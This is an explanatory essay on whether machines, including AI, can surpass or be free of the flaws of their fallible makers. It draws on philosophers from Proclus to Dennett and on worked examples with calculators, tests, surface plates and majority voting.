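# Can a machine be better than the people who made it? The argument from imperfect makers to imperfect machines

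## The argument and the conclusions it could have

Whether a machine can be better than its makers is a question in the philosophy of technology, and with the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) it has also become a common topic in newspaper opinion pages. A common argument is that people make mistakes and have limits, so whatever they build, including AI, must have faults and limits too. The usual reply is that people who cannot lift a tonne build cranes that can. The argument is older than today's AI, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener both answered versions of it in the mid-twentieth century. Whether a machine can do some particular thing better than its makers is a separate question from whether it can be free of faults, and judging the argument requires keeping the two apart.

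### The argument as people make it now

Richard Porter, a board member of a policy group called the Alfa Institute, wrote in The Blaze in 2026 that many people expect machines to be more objective and more insightful than the humans who made them. He calls this "a naïve hope" because, he argues, AI models work from "imperfect information collected, created, and input by imperfect, subjective human beings". Porter admires the engineering and grants that AI organises more information faster than people can, but he worries about misplaced trust. He tells of a business school professor who asked ChatGPT for investment advice and received a detailed account of a fund that did not exist.

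Markus Brinsa rejects the argument in his podcast episode *AI Can't Be Smarter, We Built It!*, where he gives its everyday wording as "AI can't be more intelligent than humans. After all, humans coded it." Elizabeth Scalia makes a moral version of the argument in *AI*, a column for a Catholic readership. She says that inventors bring their own failings and prejudices to what they make, so nobody should trust their machines with justice or mercy.

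Written out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

1. The people whose work goes into AI systems are fallible and limited.
2. AI systems are things that those people built.
3. Whatever fallible makers build contains flaws. (This is the *flaw premise*.)
4. Nothing can be better than its makers in any respect. (This is the *ceiling premise*.)
5. So AI systems contain flaws. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
6. So AI systems cannot do better than their makers in any respect. (From 2 and 4.)

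Porter would probably not accept line 4 as it stands, because it covers every respect, including speed, and he concedes that machines can be faster than people. He could narrow the premise to objectivity and insight, but he would then have to explain why the limit applies to them and not to speed, since everything the machine does depends equally on humans having made it.

Line 6 also doesn't use line 1. The makers' fallibility gives the argument most of its appeal, but it only determines how high the ceiling is and doesn't show that a ceiling exists.

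### Some flaw, the makers' own flaws, or a ceiling

A reader could come away from such columns with any of these beliefs:

- The machine has some flaw or other (the *some-flaw conclusion*).
- The machine has its makers' own flaws, such as their prejudices (the *inherited-flaw conclusion*).
- The machine cannot surpass its makers (the *ceiling conclusion*).

The some-flaw conclusion is the easiest to establish. Porter's invented fund establishes it for ChatGPT without any premise about makers. The flaw premise comes in only when someone extends the conclusion to every machine, including those nobody has built yet. A researcher on complex systems, writing in *Stuff*, a South African technology magazine, offers another argument, suggesting that errors may be an inescapable consequence of how AI systems work, however careful their builders are. People can also consistently accept the some-flaw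 conclusion while rejecting the ceiling. William Brown, in *Dr. Brown*, a column for a Niagara news site, accepts that AI makes mistakes and expects it to far exceed its human creators well before 2050.

Scalia's worry about inherited flaws assumes that a maker's particular faults pass into the product, a premise missing from the numbered list. JNS's *The dangers of AI* suggests that this may happen because developers build in their own outlook, or because the system picks up the prevailing opinions of the web pages it learned from. The article's example of the developers' influence is Google's image generator of 2024, which drew Vikings, the American founders and even Nazi soldiers as Black, Asian or Native American people. Google had built the system with diversity in mind, and withdrew it. The example only partly supports the inherited-flaw conclusion, because the fault came from a decision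 by the developers, but presumably none of them thought that Nazi soldiers looked like that. Likewise, ChatGPT could make its error about the professor's fund even if no author whose writing it learned from believed in the fund. A machine can have flaws that none of its makers has, so finding an error in a machine doesn't show that the machine inherited it.

The ceiling conclusion is the strongest. Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025) applies it to systems that learn from human writing, arguing that they retrieve and recombine what people already know and create nothing above it. Its evidence was that no AI had independently solved a major open problem in mathematics. That may no longer be true. Gautam Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since announced that its models solved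 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside the company have yet to confirm this. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) offers more general evidence, quoting the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that no known intelligent entity "has ever designed anything smarter than itself". Chollet's observation is about being smarter overall, so it allows for a product that is better than its maker at one thing, which the ceiling premise rules out.

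The flaw premise and the ceiling premise are independent. Even if every product of fallible makers has a flaw somewhere, a calculator could have a flaw in division and still multiply better than its designer, so the flaw premise can be true while the ceiling premise is false. The reverse is also possible. Suppose an engineer who makes mistakes about tax law, but never about adding two single digits, builds a slow device that does only such additions. The device gets all hundred possible sums right, but so does she, at least as quickly, so it is no better than she is at anything. If everything that fallible people built were like this device, the ceiling premise would be true and the flaw premise false.

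The ceiling premise can be used to argue for the some-flaw conclusion. If the makers err in some respect, and the machine can be no better than they are in that respect, then the machine errs there too. But this argument rests a modest conclusion on a much more ambitious premise, and if that premise fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion.

People move from one conclusion to another without noticing. *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, goes from a wrong football score to the question of whether AI can do anything at all. The wrong score supports only the conclusion that the machine has some flaw.

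### What "better" and "perfect" mean

In this report, *makers* are the people whose work goes into a machine. A *respect* is one measurable thing that a machine does, such as lifting, playing chess or proving theorems. A machine *surpasses* its makers in a stated respect if it does better at it than they do, and it is *perfect* in that respect if it makes no error in any case.

Suppose a pocket calculator shows eight digits, rounds the last one and keeps no hidden digits. Its designer, working with pencil and paper, needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers and sometimes makes a mistake. The calculator gives the product at once. The largest possible product, 9999 × 9999 = 99,980,001, fits on the display, so if the circuit is sound, the calculator multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly and is better at it than its designer.

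When the calculator divides 2 by 3, it shows 0.6666667, and when it multiplies that by 3, it shows 2.0000001. The designer knows that the two operations cancel, so she answers 2. The calculator would still easily beat her in a timed test of a thousand random divisions, so it surpasses her at division as well, despite this error. A machine surpasses its maker if it scores better over a whole range of cases, but a single error is enough to make it imperfect. Whether a result counts as an error depends on the *specification*, the statement of what the machine is supposed to do. The answer 0.6666667 is correct if the calculator is supposed to give the quotient to seven decimal places, but wrong if it is supposed to give the exact quotient.

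Defenders of a ceiling sometimes mean a limit on something other than performance. Evolution News' *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) accepts that the calculating machine of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, may have beaten him at some arithmetic, but denies that it exceeded him in "order of being". That may well be right, but an order of being is not a respect in the sense defined here, because nobody can measure it by what the machine does. A ceiling on orders of being would therefore not limit how well a machine calculates or does anything else that people can score.

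An essay published by the University of Sydney objects to the word "surpass" because it assumes that AI and human intelligence are somehow similar. The objection has force against loose talk of machines becoming "smarter than us", but less against a comparison in a stated respect, which requires only a shared measure. A calculator works nothing like its designer's mind, yet we can still count how many answers each gets right. The forum post *AI can only find answers that exist to be found* recommends asking "surpass us at what", which is a good habit even for those who reject its wider thesis that AI only searches spaces people have already defined.

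### How people make AI systems

Who the makers are depends on how the system came about.

Programmers write some software by hand, spelling out each step the computer takes. The calculator's division routine, for example, takes two numbers, subtracts and shifts in a certain order, and rounds at the eighth digit. A person chose each of those rules and could point to the line that contains it.

A *model*, by contrast, is a formula with adjustable numbers, or parameters, and *training* is the automatic adjustment of those numbers until the formula fits a set of examples or earns a higher score. A very small model might estimate the price of a house as *a* × floor area + *b*. The training program starts with arbitrary values for *a* and *b*, compares the estimates with the prices of houses already sold, adjusts both numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A person chose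 the form of the equation and the list of houses, but the training program set the final values of *a* and *b*. The largest models are made in the same way, with vastly more parameters. Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, reports estimates of 5 to 10 trillion for the most advanced ones, though the companies keep the real figures secret. Kim explains in *AI can’t just be built. It must be taught* that researchers decide the overall architecture and the training procedure, while the connections inside emerge from training. Even the developers cannot predict with certainty how their model will answer a particular question.

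A *language model* is a model that engineers train on text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next in the text, so no person has to mark them. Once people are using the model, its parameters stay fixed. Chatbots usually combine a language model with ordinary software. Reza Shahamiri, in the University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence’s limited ‘intelligence’* (2026), notes that they pass complex equations to programs that people wrote by hand.

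In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, and the training program adjusts it according to a score for the results. To train a system to play noughts and crosses, for example, engineers supply the rules and a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The system plays thousands of games against itself, and after each game the training program makes the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. No person shows it a good move. Developers also use the method on language models that have already learned from text. The score then comes from people's ratings of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether computer code passes its tests. If developers choose the score badly, the system gets steadily better at the wrong thing.

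### Better than whom?

The calculator had one designer or a small team, while a language model has the engineers who set up its training, the people who rated its answers, and the millions who wrote the text it was trained on. The claim that a machine cannot surpass its makers means something different for each of these groups.

An invented example shows how much the choice of conclusion matters. A lawyer, a doctor and a machine that engineers trained on the work of both each take an exam in law and an exam in medicine.

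| | Law | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Doctor | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Machine | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Lawyer and doctor together, each answering in their own field | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The machine scores much higher in total than either person, but it does not outscore the two as a team, or the better of them in either subject. Any of these results would make an accurate headline.

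Celeste Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a machine that outdoes individuals has not outdone humanity. TRT World's *AI could become smarter than us* treats the whole species as the maker and calls it a misconception that machines carrying humanity's "entire legacy of knowledge" will surpass us.

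The larger the group that counts as the makers, the harder the ceiling conclusion is to refute, and the less it rules out. If "makers" means one programmer, a single program that beats its author refutes it. If "makers" means everyone who has ever lived, a machine would have to do something that no person or group has managed, which is much harder but still possible. If "humanity" means people together with all their tools, the machine is one of those tools. No machine could then surpass humanity, because humanity could always use the machine. Brinsa's everyday version switches groups within two sentences, from the people who coded the system, a few thousand at most, to all the people it supposedly cannot outdo, which is everyone.

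### The opposite mistake

Enthusiasts make the opposite error to the ceiling argument. When a machine surpasses people in one respect, they conclude that it is perfect in that respect or superior in every other.

Tennis is an example of the leap to perfection. According to Porter, players trust electronic line calls more than human ones, though errors such as inconsistent ball marks have shaken that trust. The electronic system may well make fewer mistakes than line judges, which would be a reason to prefer it but not to think that any given call is right.

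The leap to general superiority is more common. First Things' *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing* criticizes observers who predict that computers will soon match and then exceed human intelligence because they now do many tasks once reserved to humans. The prediction may come true, but it needs more support than a list of tasks. Mukunda, whose column The Korea Times also ran, points out that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all offer plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Work on curing cancer gives slow and messy results. A record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about medicine, though it doesn't prove that AI will fail there. Brilliance may also be a small part of what a task requires. By one historian's calculation, the physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the cost of the project that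 built the atomic bomb, and the plants producing uranium and plutonium for 80 percent. Mukunda also cites Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, who in 1903 had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but whose aeroplane crashed while theirs flew.

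## The principle that an effect cannot be better than its cause

People who use the ceiling premise rarely argue for it, perhaps because it sounds like the common-sense remark that nobody can give what they don't have. Philosophers have argued for it, though, usually as a case of the general principle that no effect can be better than its cause. Making a thing is one way of causing it, so the principle would mean that no machine can be better than its makers.

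### Proclus's proof

Proclus, who taught in Athens in the fifth century, gives a version of the argument in *Metaphysical Elements* (English translation 1909), also known as *Elements of Theology*. The book sets out 211 propositions with proofs, in the manner of Euclid's geometry. Proposition 7 is that whatever produces something is better than the thing it produces. Proclus proves it by ruling out that the product is equal to its producer or better than it.

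Suppose the product is equal to its producer. Then it must also be able to produce things, or it would lack a power that its producer has. If everything always produces its equal, all things are equal and nothing is better than anything else, which Proclus takes to be absurd. If instead the product makes something unequal to itself, it differs in power from its producer, which made an equal, so the two were not equal.

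Now suppose the product is better than its producer. Whatever gives a thing its being also gives it its powers, so the producer had those powers and could have made itself just as good. It would also have wanted to, because all things desire the good. It would therefore have improved itself before it improved anything else.

Both halves of the proof have gaps. If causes produced only their equals, all things would be equal only if everything descended from a single source, since two families of animals could each breed true forever while one remained better than the other. Proclus believed that everything does descend from a single source, but one of his proofs of this, at proposition 11, uses proposition 7 as a premise. The gap in the other half is that being able to make a thing doesn't mean being able to become it. A lens grinder can make a telescope that shows craters on the Moon, but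 she can't give her own eyes that power.

Proclus might answer that he did not mean causes like a lens grinder, who only rearranges material that already exists. In his system, bodies depend on souls, souls on a universal intellect, and everything on a first principle he calls the One. Proclus holds that a cause of this kind gives other things their being out of its own nature, as a soul gives a body the power to move itself. That answer may make the proposition defensible, but the proposition then no longer applies to human makers. The answer has to exclude them, because proposition 7 rules out even an effect equal to its cause, and parents often have children as healthy as themselves.

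### Descartes and the degrees of reality

The French philosopher René Descartes needed only a weaker principle, which allows an effect to equal its cause. In the Third Meditation, Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; English version 2004), argues that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing does. An effect can get its reality only from its cause, he reasons, and the cause can't hand over what it hasn't got. Any surplus in the effect would have come from nothing. (A different thought from his First Meditation, about what a weak creator would be likely to produce, is closer to the flaw premise.)

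Descartes ranked things by how much reality they have, using three levels. At the top is an infinite substance, God. Below God are finite substances, such as a stone or a human mind. At the bottom are modes, the qualities that substances have, such as a stone's shape or motion.

A cause can contain what is in its effect in two ways. It contains a property *formally* if it has that property, as a hot stove does when it warms a pan. It contains a property *eminently* if it has something of a higher order that enables it to produce the property. On this view, God is not hot but can make things hot, and so contains heat eminently. Descartes takes his own mind to have no size, shape or position, but thinks it may contain these eminently, because a mind is a substance and they are only modes.

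Descartes's application of the principle to himself matters for human makers. A machine is a finite substance, or a collection of them, and its skill at arithmetic is a mode. Its designer is also a finite substance, so by Descartes's measure she has enough reality to cause any quality a machine could have, including qualities she lacks. The principle would rule out her making an infinite being, but not a machine that multiplies faster than she does. Anyone who wants to show that a machine cannot outperform its maker needs a finer scale than substance and mode.

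### The idea of an intricate machine

Descartes seems to use a finer scale in one place, where his example is a machine. In Part I, section 17 of *Principles of Philosophy* (1644; English version 2008), he imagines someone who has an idea of a highly intricate machine, and asks where the idea came from. Perhaps the person once saw such a machine that somebody else had built, or perhaps he was skilled in mechanics, or simply brilliant, and thought of it himself.

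The idea contains the intricacy only *representatively*, as a drawing of a clock contains three hundred wheels. Descartes claims that the cause of the idea must contain all of this intricacy in reality, either formally or eminently. If the person saw a clock, that clock easily meets the condition, because it really had three hundred wheels. An inventor has no wheels inside him, so his mechanical skill must contain the intricacy eminently. Descartes doesn't allow the answer that the inventor copied the idea from another idea, and so on without end, because the series must eventually reach an original.

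He uses the example as a model for the idea of God. People have an idea of a being with every perfection but plainly lack those perfections themselves, so he argues that the idea must come from a being that has them.

But it is unclear what it means for skill to contain the intricacy of the clock. Suppose the inventor works for a year, adding a few wheels at a time and drawing each one before he thinks about the next. He never holds more than a dozen wheels in mind, and at the end he can follow the complete drawing only by tracing it with a finger. Our only evidence that his skill contained all three hundred wheels from the start would be that he finished the clock. The mathematician John von Neumann later asked a related question, whether a machine can build another more complicated than itself.

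Descartes also qualifies the principle by saying that the perfection must exist in the cause at least where this is the first and principal cause. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared the English version, notes that this seems to let a perfection pass through intermediate causes that don't have it. Bennett thinks this would destroy the proof of God and doubts that Descartes meant it, though he finds the words hard to read in any other way. If Descartes did mean it, the principle sets no limit on human makers, because anyone who believes that God is the first cause must count every engineer as an intermediate one.

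### Flies and houses

Descartes had the manuscript of the *Meditations* sent to several critics before publication, and he printed their objections with his replies. The Second Objections, which the friar Marin Mersenne collected, include an apparent counterexample to the principle. Most people then believed that sun, rain and earth produce plants, as well as flies and other animals. According to the objection, life is nobler than anything in sun, rain or earth, so an effect can have a perfection that its causes lack.

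Descartes replied that animals have no reason, so any perfection in them is also present in lifeless bodies. If they did have some further perfection, they must have had another cause besides sun, rain and earth. He said it would be irrational to doubt the principle merely because one hadn't yet found that other cause.

The critics' biology was wrong, since flies come from the eggs of other flies, but Descartes's reply still bears on what counts as a perfection. He regarded an animal as a very complex machine. If a fly has no perfection that mud lacks, then organisation and ability aren't perfections, and a limit on perfection doesn't limit ability. That is hard to reconcile with the *Principles*, where a machine's intricacy needs an adequate cause. The remark about missing causes also means that no observation could refute the principle, because whenever an effect turns out better than its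 known causes, a defender can infer an unknown one.

Mersenne's group also objected that a person with some degree of perfection can think of a greater degree, then one greater still, and so form the idea of a perfect being unaided. Descartes accepted that people can form the idea themselves, but denied that they would have this power if God had not made them. This may be a good answer for a religious reader, but Descartes has still conceded, for everyday purposes, the critics' point that a limited mind can work step by step to the idea of something far above it.

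Pierre Gassendi, who wrote the Fifth Objections, thought that Descartes had confused the agent that makes a thing with the material it is made from. The principle holds for materials, since a house can't contain more timber than went into it. But a builder doesn't have the reality of the house in himself. He takes materials from elsewhere and puts them into the house.

Descartes answered that this gets things backwards, because a heap of bricks doesn't contain the form of a house and only the builder can supply it. He has a point about a house built to a plan, but the plan doesn't determine everything about the house. A house may stand for three hundred years though its builder died at seventy, because its durability comes from the stone, the mortar and the way the walls carry the load. The builder needs to know which arrangement lasts, and his master may have taught him only that, but he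 doesn't need to be durable himself.

In another exchange with Gassendi, Descartes himself insisted that arranging existing parts counts as making something. Gassendi had claimed that the mind invents no ideas, but only assembles pieces that come in through the senses. Descartes retorted that, by that argument, the Greek sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, because he didn't get the marble from within himself. An imaginary monster consists in the way its parts fit together, and whoever put them together made it. That seems right, and it means that a maker can add something new to old materials. The retort sets no limit on how good the new thing can be.

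### Hume, Mill and the evidence of experience

Descartes thought that anyone who thought carefully about his principle would see that it was true. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that we can learn what a cause can produce by reasoning alone. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that reasoning alone cannot rule out that a falling pebble might put out the Sun. We know that it won't because we have seen how pebbles behave. If Hume is right, the claim that an effect is never better than its cause can only be a generalisation from cases, and a single clear exception would refute it.

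A defender of Descartes could say that the principle rests on a firmer axiom, that nothing comes from nothing. Hume didn't accept that this axiom was certain either, but one can accept it and still reject the principle. When a chemist mixes colourless solutions of lead nitrate and potassium iodide, a bright yellow solid appears. The yellow has a cause, so it didn't come from nothing, but neither solution was yellow beforehand. Descartes's argument works only if causes already have the properties they give their effects, and in chemistry they often don't.

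Hume's best-known example of a product that outdoes its maker is in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. In Part V, the character Philo attacks the argument that a world this fine must have had a supremely wise designer. He says that a ship is so complicated and useful that we imagine its carpenter must be ingenious, then find he is "a stupid mechanic" who copied other builders. The trade had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes, corrections and arguments. Philo suggests that worlds might have come about in the same way, with many bungled attempts before this one.

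The ship is therefore a better way to cross an ocean than anything the carpenter could have worked out. Counting everyone who contributed to the trade as the ship's makers, since their combined knowledge went into it, gives up the principle for the individual builder. The principle isn't obviously true of the group either. Some builder long ago may have widened a hull because he had wide planks, and later builders may have copied him because his boat came home. The French philosopher Alain made this point about fishing boats in 1908. Builders copy old boats, but badly built ones sink after a voyage or two, so nobody copies them. A good hull can emerge this way without anyone ever knowing why it is good.

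In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* classed a closely related principle as a fallacy. Book V, chapter III covers assumptions that people make about nature before observing it, including the assumption that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon. Mill's examples include the old medical practice of treating jaundice, which turns the skin yellow, with yellow turmeric, and asthma with the lungs of the fox, an animal with strong breath.

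Mill's criticism does not quite fit Descartes, who used eminent containment precisely so that a cause need not resemble its effect. In the Third Meditation, Descartes also warns against assuming such a resemblance. He has one idea of the Sun from his eyes, in which it is very small, and another from astronomy, in which it is many times larger than the Earth. The first seems to come most directly from the Sun but resembles it least. Mill's criticism applies better to the everyday belief that fallible people must make fallible things because like produces like.

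In his essay *Theism*, published in 1874, Mill wrote that some people think it self-evident that no cause can produce something nobler than itself. He objected that the higher plants and animals are far nobler than the soil and manure that nourish them. This is Mersenne's objection with a biologically sounder example. It is open to the same reply, that soil and manure are only part of the cause, since a plant also needs a seed, which came from an equally noble plant.

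### A maker that knows nothing

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection removes the defence based on seeds and eggs, because it explains where the first noble plant came from. Living things vary, offspring tend to inherit their parents' variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 carries a variant that gives it 1 percent more descendants per generation than the rest. If we ignore luck, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.01ⁿ ÷ 9,999. Carriers make up half the population after about 926 generations and 99 percent after about 1,390. Further improvements that arise among them can spread in the same way. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process has produced eyes, wings and human brains without requiring anything to understand what an eye is for.

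Robert Beverley MacKenzie, an early critic of Darwin, was appalled by this implication. He complained in 1868 that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman. He said the theory's basic principle was that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a strange inversion of reasoning and expected readers to find it ridiculous.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the passage with delight in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), because he thinks MacKenzie described the theory accurately and was wrong only to reject it. Dennett calls the older view the trickle-down theory of creation. He says it seems natural because we see potters make pots and never see a pot make a potter. He later paired Darwin with Turing, who had shown that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

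Natural selection is a strong counterexample to the general principle, because it has no intelligence and some of its products are intelligent. It doesn't directly refute the ceiling premise, which is about makers, because natural selection is not a maker in the ordinary sense. Someone could hold that mindless processes can produce things better than themselves and that people can't. But the premise relied on a supposed law about all causes, and without that law its defenders need another reason to think that people are more limited in this way than mindless processes are.

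Religious defenders of the principle can draw on Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who taught that an effect exists beforehand in its cause's power, and that a cause of a higher kind may contain it in a higher way. Edward Feser, a present-day follower of Aquinas, explains this with money. I can give you twenty dollars because I have a twenty-dollar note in my pocket, because I have the sum in the bank, or because I control the press that prints the notes. In each case I have the twenty dollars in some way, but I have the note itself only in the first. Feser thinks evolution fits this scheme. A new species may go beyond its parents, but not beyond everything that brought it about, which includes the genetic material, the mutations, the environment and, behind all of these, God.

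A believer can also deny that selection produced the human intellect. Catholic teaching, for example, permits the view that the human body evolved but holds that God creates each soul directly. The intellect would then not be a counterexample to the principle, though eyes and wings still would be.

Feser's answer is consistent, and nothing in biology refutes it, but it doesn't support the ceiling premise. If the parents of a new species can have offspring better than themselves because many other causes contribute, then engineers can make machines better than themselves for the same reason. Engineers also rely on materials, natural laws and other people's discoveries, and on Feser's view God contributes to their work too.

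### What a higher form amounts to

The principle survives all these cases because a cause can contain a property eminently, or in a higher form, so its value depends on what that means. On one reading, the cause has the power to produce the property. The principle is then always true, but only because it means that whatever causes a thing is able to cause it. The designer of a pocket calculator would contain instant multiplication eminently because she built a device that does it, even if she multiplies slowly herself. Since building a device is enough to satisfy the principle, we can't use it to predict what she will be unable to build.

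Descartes would want more than that. He thinks the cause must rank at least as high as the effect on a scale we can apply before we know what the cause has produced. His own scale of substances and modes meets this requirement and may even be right, but it gives the inventor of a clock the same rank as a stone. Like a ranking by "order of being", it sets no limit on how well a machine can perform.

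To get such a limit, a defender of the principle would have to rank makers and products by what they can do and make the testable claim that no product ranks above its maker.

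## Fallible makers as evidence of a flawed product

The flaw premise is that whatever fallible makers build contains flaws. It is something like a lesson from experience, since most people have owned something badly designed, and programmers know how rarely a program works the first time. The premise isn't a comparison between products and their makers, so it could be true even if effects are often better than their causes.

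The premise is false as a law without exceptions. A person can check all hundred sums on the single-digit adding device described earlier, and if every sum is right, the device adds perfectly despite its fallible maker. But few machines have so few cases to check. For the rest, it is more plausible to claim that a machine built by fallible people probably has a flaw somewhere. The makers here are the individual designers, programmers and machinists who build and check a product.

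### When an origin is fair evidence

The *genetic fallacy* is accepting or rejecting something because of where it came from while ignoring evidence about the thing itself. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists have since tested the structure in many ways, so the unreliability of daydreams is no reason to reject it.

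An origin can still be fair evidence. If a dairy has sold contaminated milk three times this year, a shopper who knows nothing else about one of its bottles has a good reason to leave it on the shelf, because milk from a dairy with that record is more likely to be contaminated. A laboratory test of that bottle would be better evidence, and the shopper would commit the fallacy by ignoring the result and still arguing only from the dairy's record.

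In his First Meditation, Descartes argues that the less powerful his maker was, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always deceived, since being deceived is an imperfection. He is addressing people who would rather deny an all-powerful God than accept that everything else is uncertain, and he lets them suppose that he came to exist through fate, chance or a long chain of causes.

Descartes was right to put this in terms of likelihood, but his inference leaves out any process that might remove errors after the author has made them. Natural selection is a very weak author, since it works without any knowledge. Yet animals with very unreliable eyesight tended to leave fewer offspring, so such eyesight became rare. Human makers can also discard or repair faulty products before anyone relies on them.

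A reply to scepticism by the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid also applies to the argument from imperfect makers. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he answers a sceptic who trusts reason but not the senses. Reid asks why he should believe reason more than the senses when "they came both out of the same shop". He argues that if their maker gave him one faulty faculty, the other could be faulty too.

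If we should reject AI purely because fallible people made it, we should also reject this argument, since a fallible person made it too. The critic can avoid this problem by claiming only that the products of fallible people are likely to have flaws. That is a reasonable claim and a reason to check both the machine and the argument, but it doesn't show that either is flawed.

### What passing a test does to the odds

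Suppose engineers know from past projects that 90 percent of machines of a certain kind are built with a serious flaw. They have a test that catches 95 percent of flawed machines and never flags a sound one. Of 1,000 new machines, 900 are flawed and 100 are sound. The test catches 855 of the flawed machines and misses 45, while all 100 sound ones pass. So 145 machines pass, and the share of these with a serious flaw is 45 ÷ 145, or about 31 percent.

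The engineers then give the 145 machines a second, equally good test that is independent of the first, meaning that a flawed machine that passed the first test is no more likely than any other flawed machine to pass the second. The second test misses 5 percent of the 45 remaining flawed machines, or 2.25 on average. The chance that a machine that passed both tests is flawed is now 2.25 ÷ 102.25, or about 2 percent. In general, if the chance of a flaw before testing is *p* and each test misses a flaw with probability *m*, the chance after *n* independent passes is *pmⁿ* ÷ (*pmⁿ* + 1 − *p*).

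The workshop's record still matters after a machine passes a test. If a better workshop produced flawed machines only half the time, its machines would have about a 5 percent chance of a flaw after one pass and 0.25 percent after two. The gap between the workshops is 40 percentage points before testing, 26 after one pass and 2 after two. Origins therefore still matter once there is direct evidence, but they matter less as that evidence accumulates.

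All this depends on the tests being independent. Suppose that 40 of the 45 flawed machines that passed the first test fail only in cold weather, and that both tests take place in a warm laboratory. The second test will catch nearly all of the other 5 but none of the 40. That leaves 140 machines, 40 of them flawed, so the chance of a flaw is still about 29 percent, and further tests in the same laboratory won't reduce it.

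| Tests passed | Chance of a serious flaw if the tests are independent | Chance if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 31% | 31% |
| Two | 2.2% | 29% |
| Three | 0.1% | 29% |

Fallible people also make the tests, as a defender of the flaw premise might object, and the example allows for this by letting each test miss one flaw in twenty. An imperfect test can still expose a machine's flaws if the two don't go wrong in the same cases. But if the same people built the machine and wrote the test, anything they misunderstood may be wrong in both. So in judging a tested machine, the makers' fallibility matters less than whether the tests share their mistakes.

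### Making a flat surface without a flat surface

Machinists check whether a part is flat by comparing it with a surface plate, a slab of iron with a very flat face. Whoever made the first plate had no flat surface to compare it with. The nineteenth-century English engineer Joseph Whitworth made flat plates by a method that doesn't need one.

The machinist spreads a thin film of pigment on one plate and lays a second plate on it. If both were flat, the colour would transfer evenly. Instead it appears in patches, which mark the high spots. The machinist scrapes these down and repeats the process, and the plates gradually fit each other better.

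Two plates may fit each other without being flat, though. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, reproduces Whitworth's explanation that "the coincidence of two surfaces would not prove them to be planes". One may be slightly domed and the other hollow by the same amount. So Whitworth took a third plate and adjusted all three until every pair fitted. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* notes that he was following Henry Maudslay, an earlier engineer, in using three plates.

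A little algebra shows why the third plate matters. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces above a true plane at a certain point, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit at that point if the hump on one fills the hollow in the other, so that the heights add up to zero. With only two plates, the single condition is *a* + *b* = 0, and a hump of 0.01 mm facing a hollow of 0.01 mm satisfies it. With three plates, the conditions are:

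- *a* + *b* = 0
- *b* + *c* = 0
- *a* + *c* = 0

The first two equations make *c* equal to *a*, so the third becomes 2*a* = 0, and all three heights must be zero. If A is domed and B is hollow, C would have to be hollow to fit A and domed to fit B, which is impossible.

But the algebra assumes that the same points on each plate always meet. Turning a plate face down reverses it from left to right, so its left edge meets the right edge of the plate below. Suppose three square plates have the same twist, with the top-left and bottom-right corners high and the other two low. When the machinist lays one face down on another, each high corner meets a low one, so every pair fits perfectly although none is flat.

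The remedy in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a web page for amateur machinists, is to repeat the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned 90 degrees. High corners then meet high corners, and the colour shows where they touch. Quarter turns can still miss a surface with four high and four low areas alternating around its centre, because it can look the same after each turn. Three such plates could still fit together, though an eighth of a turn would expose the error.

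Matching three plates can make them much flatter than a machinist could by eye. It can't ensure the "perfectly flat surfaces" that the museum's entry claims, because the colouring can't reveal bumps much smaller than the thickness of the film. The machinist may often misjudge a spot or scrape too deeply, but the next comparison will show the mistake. An error can survive only if all three plates have matching errors, as the twisted plates do, and turning the plates removes most of those matches.

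### Voting among unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His simplest method was to give the same input to three copies of a device and accept the answer that at least two of them give.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others. The majority vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3*η*²(1 − *η*), or if all three are, which has probability *η*³. The total is 3*η*² − 2*η*³. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time and the vote counter never fails, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, less than a thirtieth as often as a single copy.

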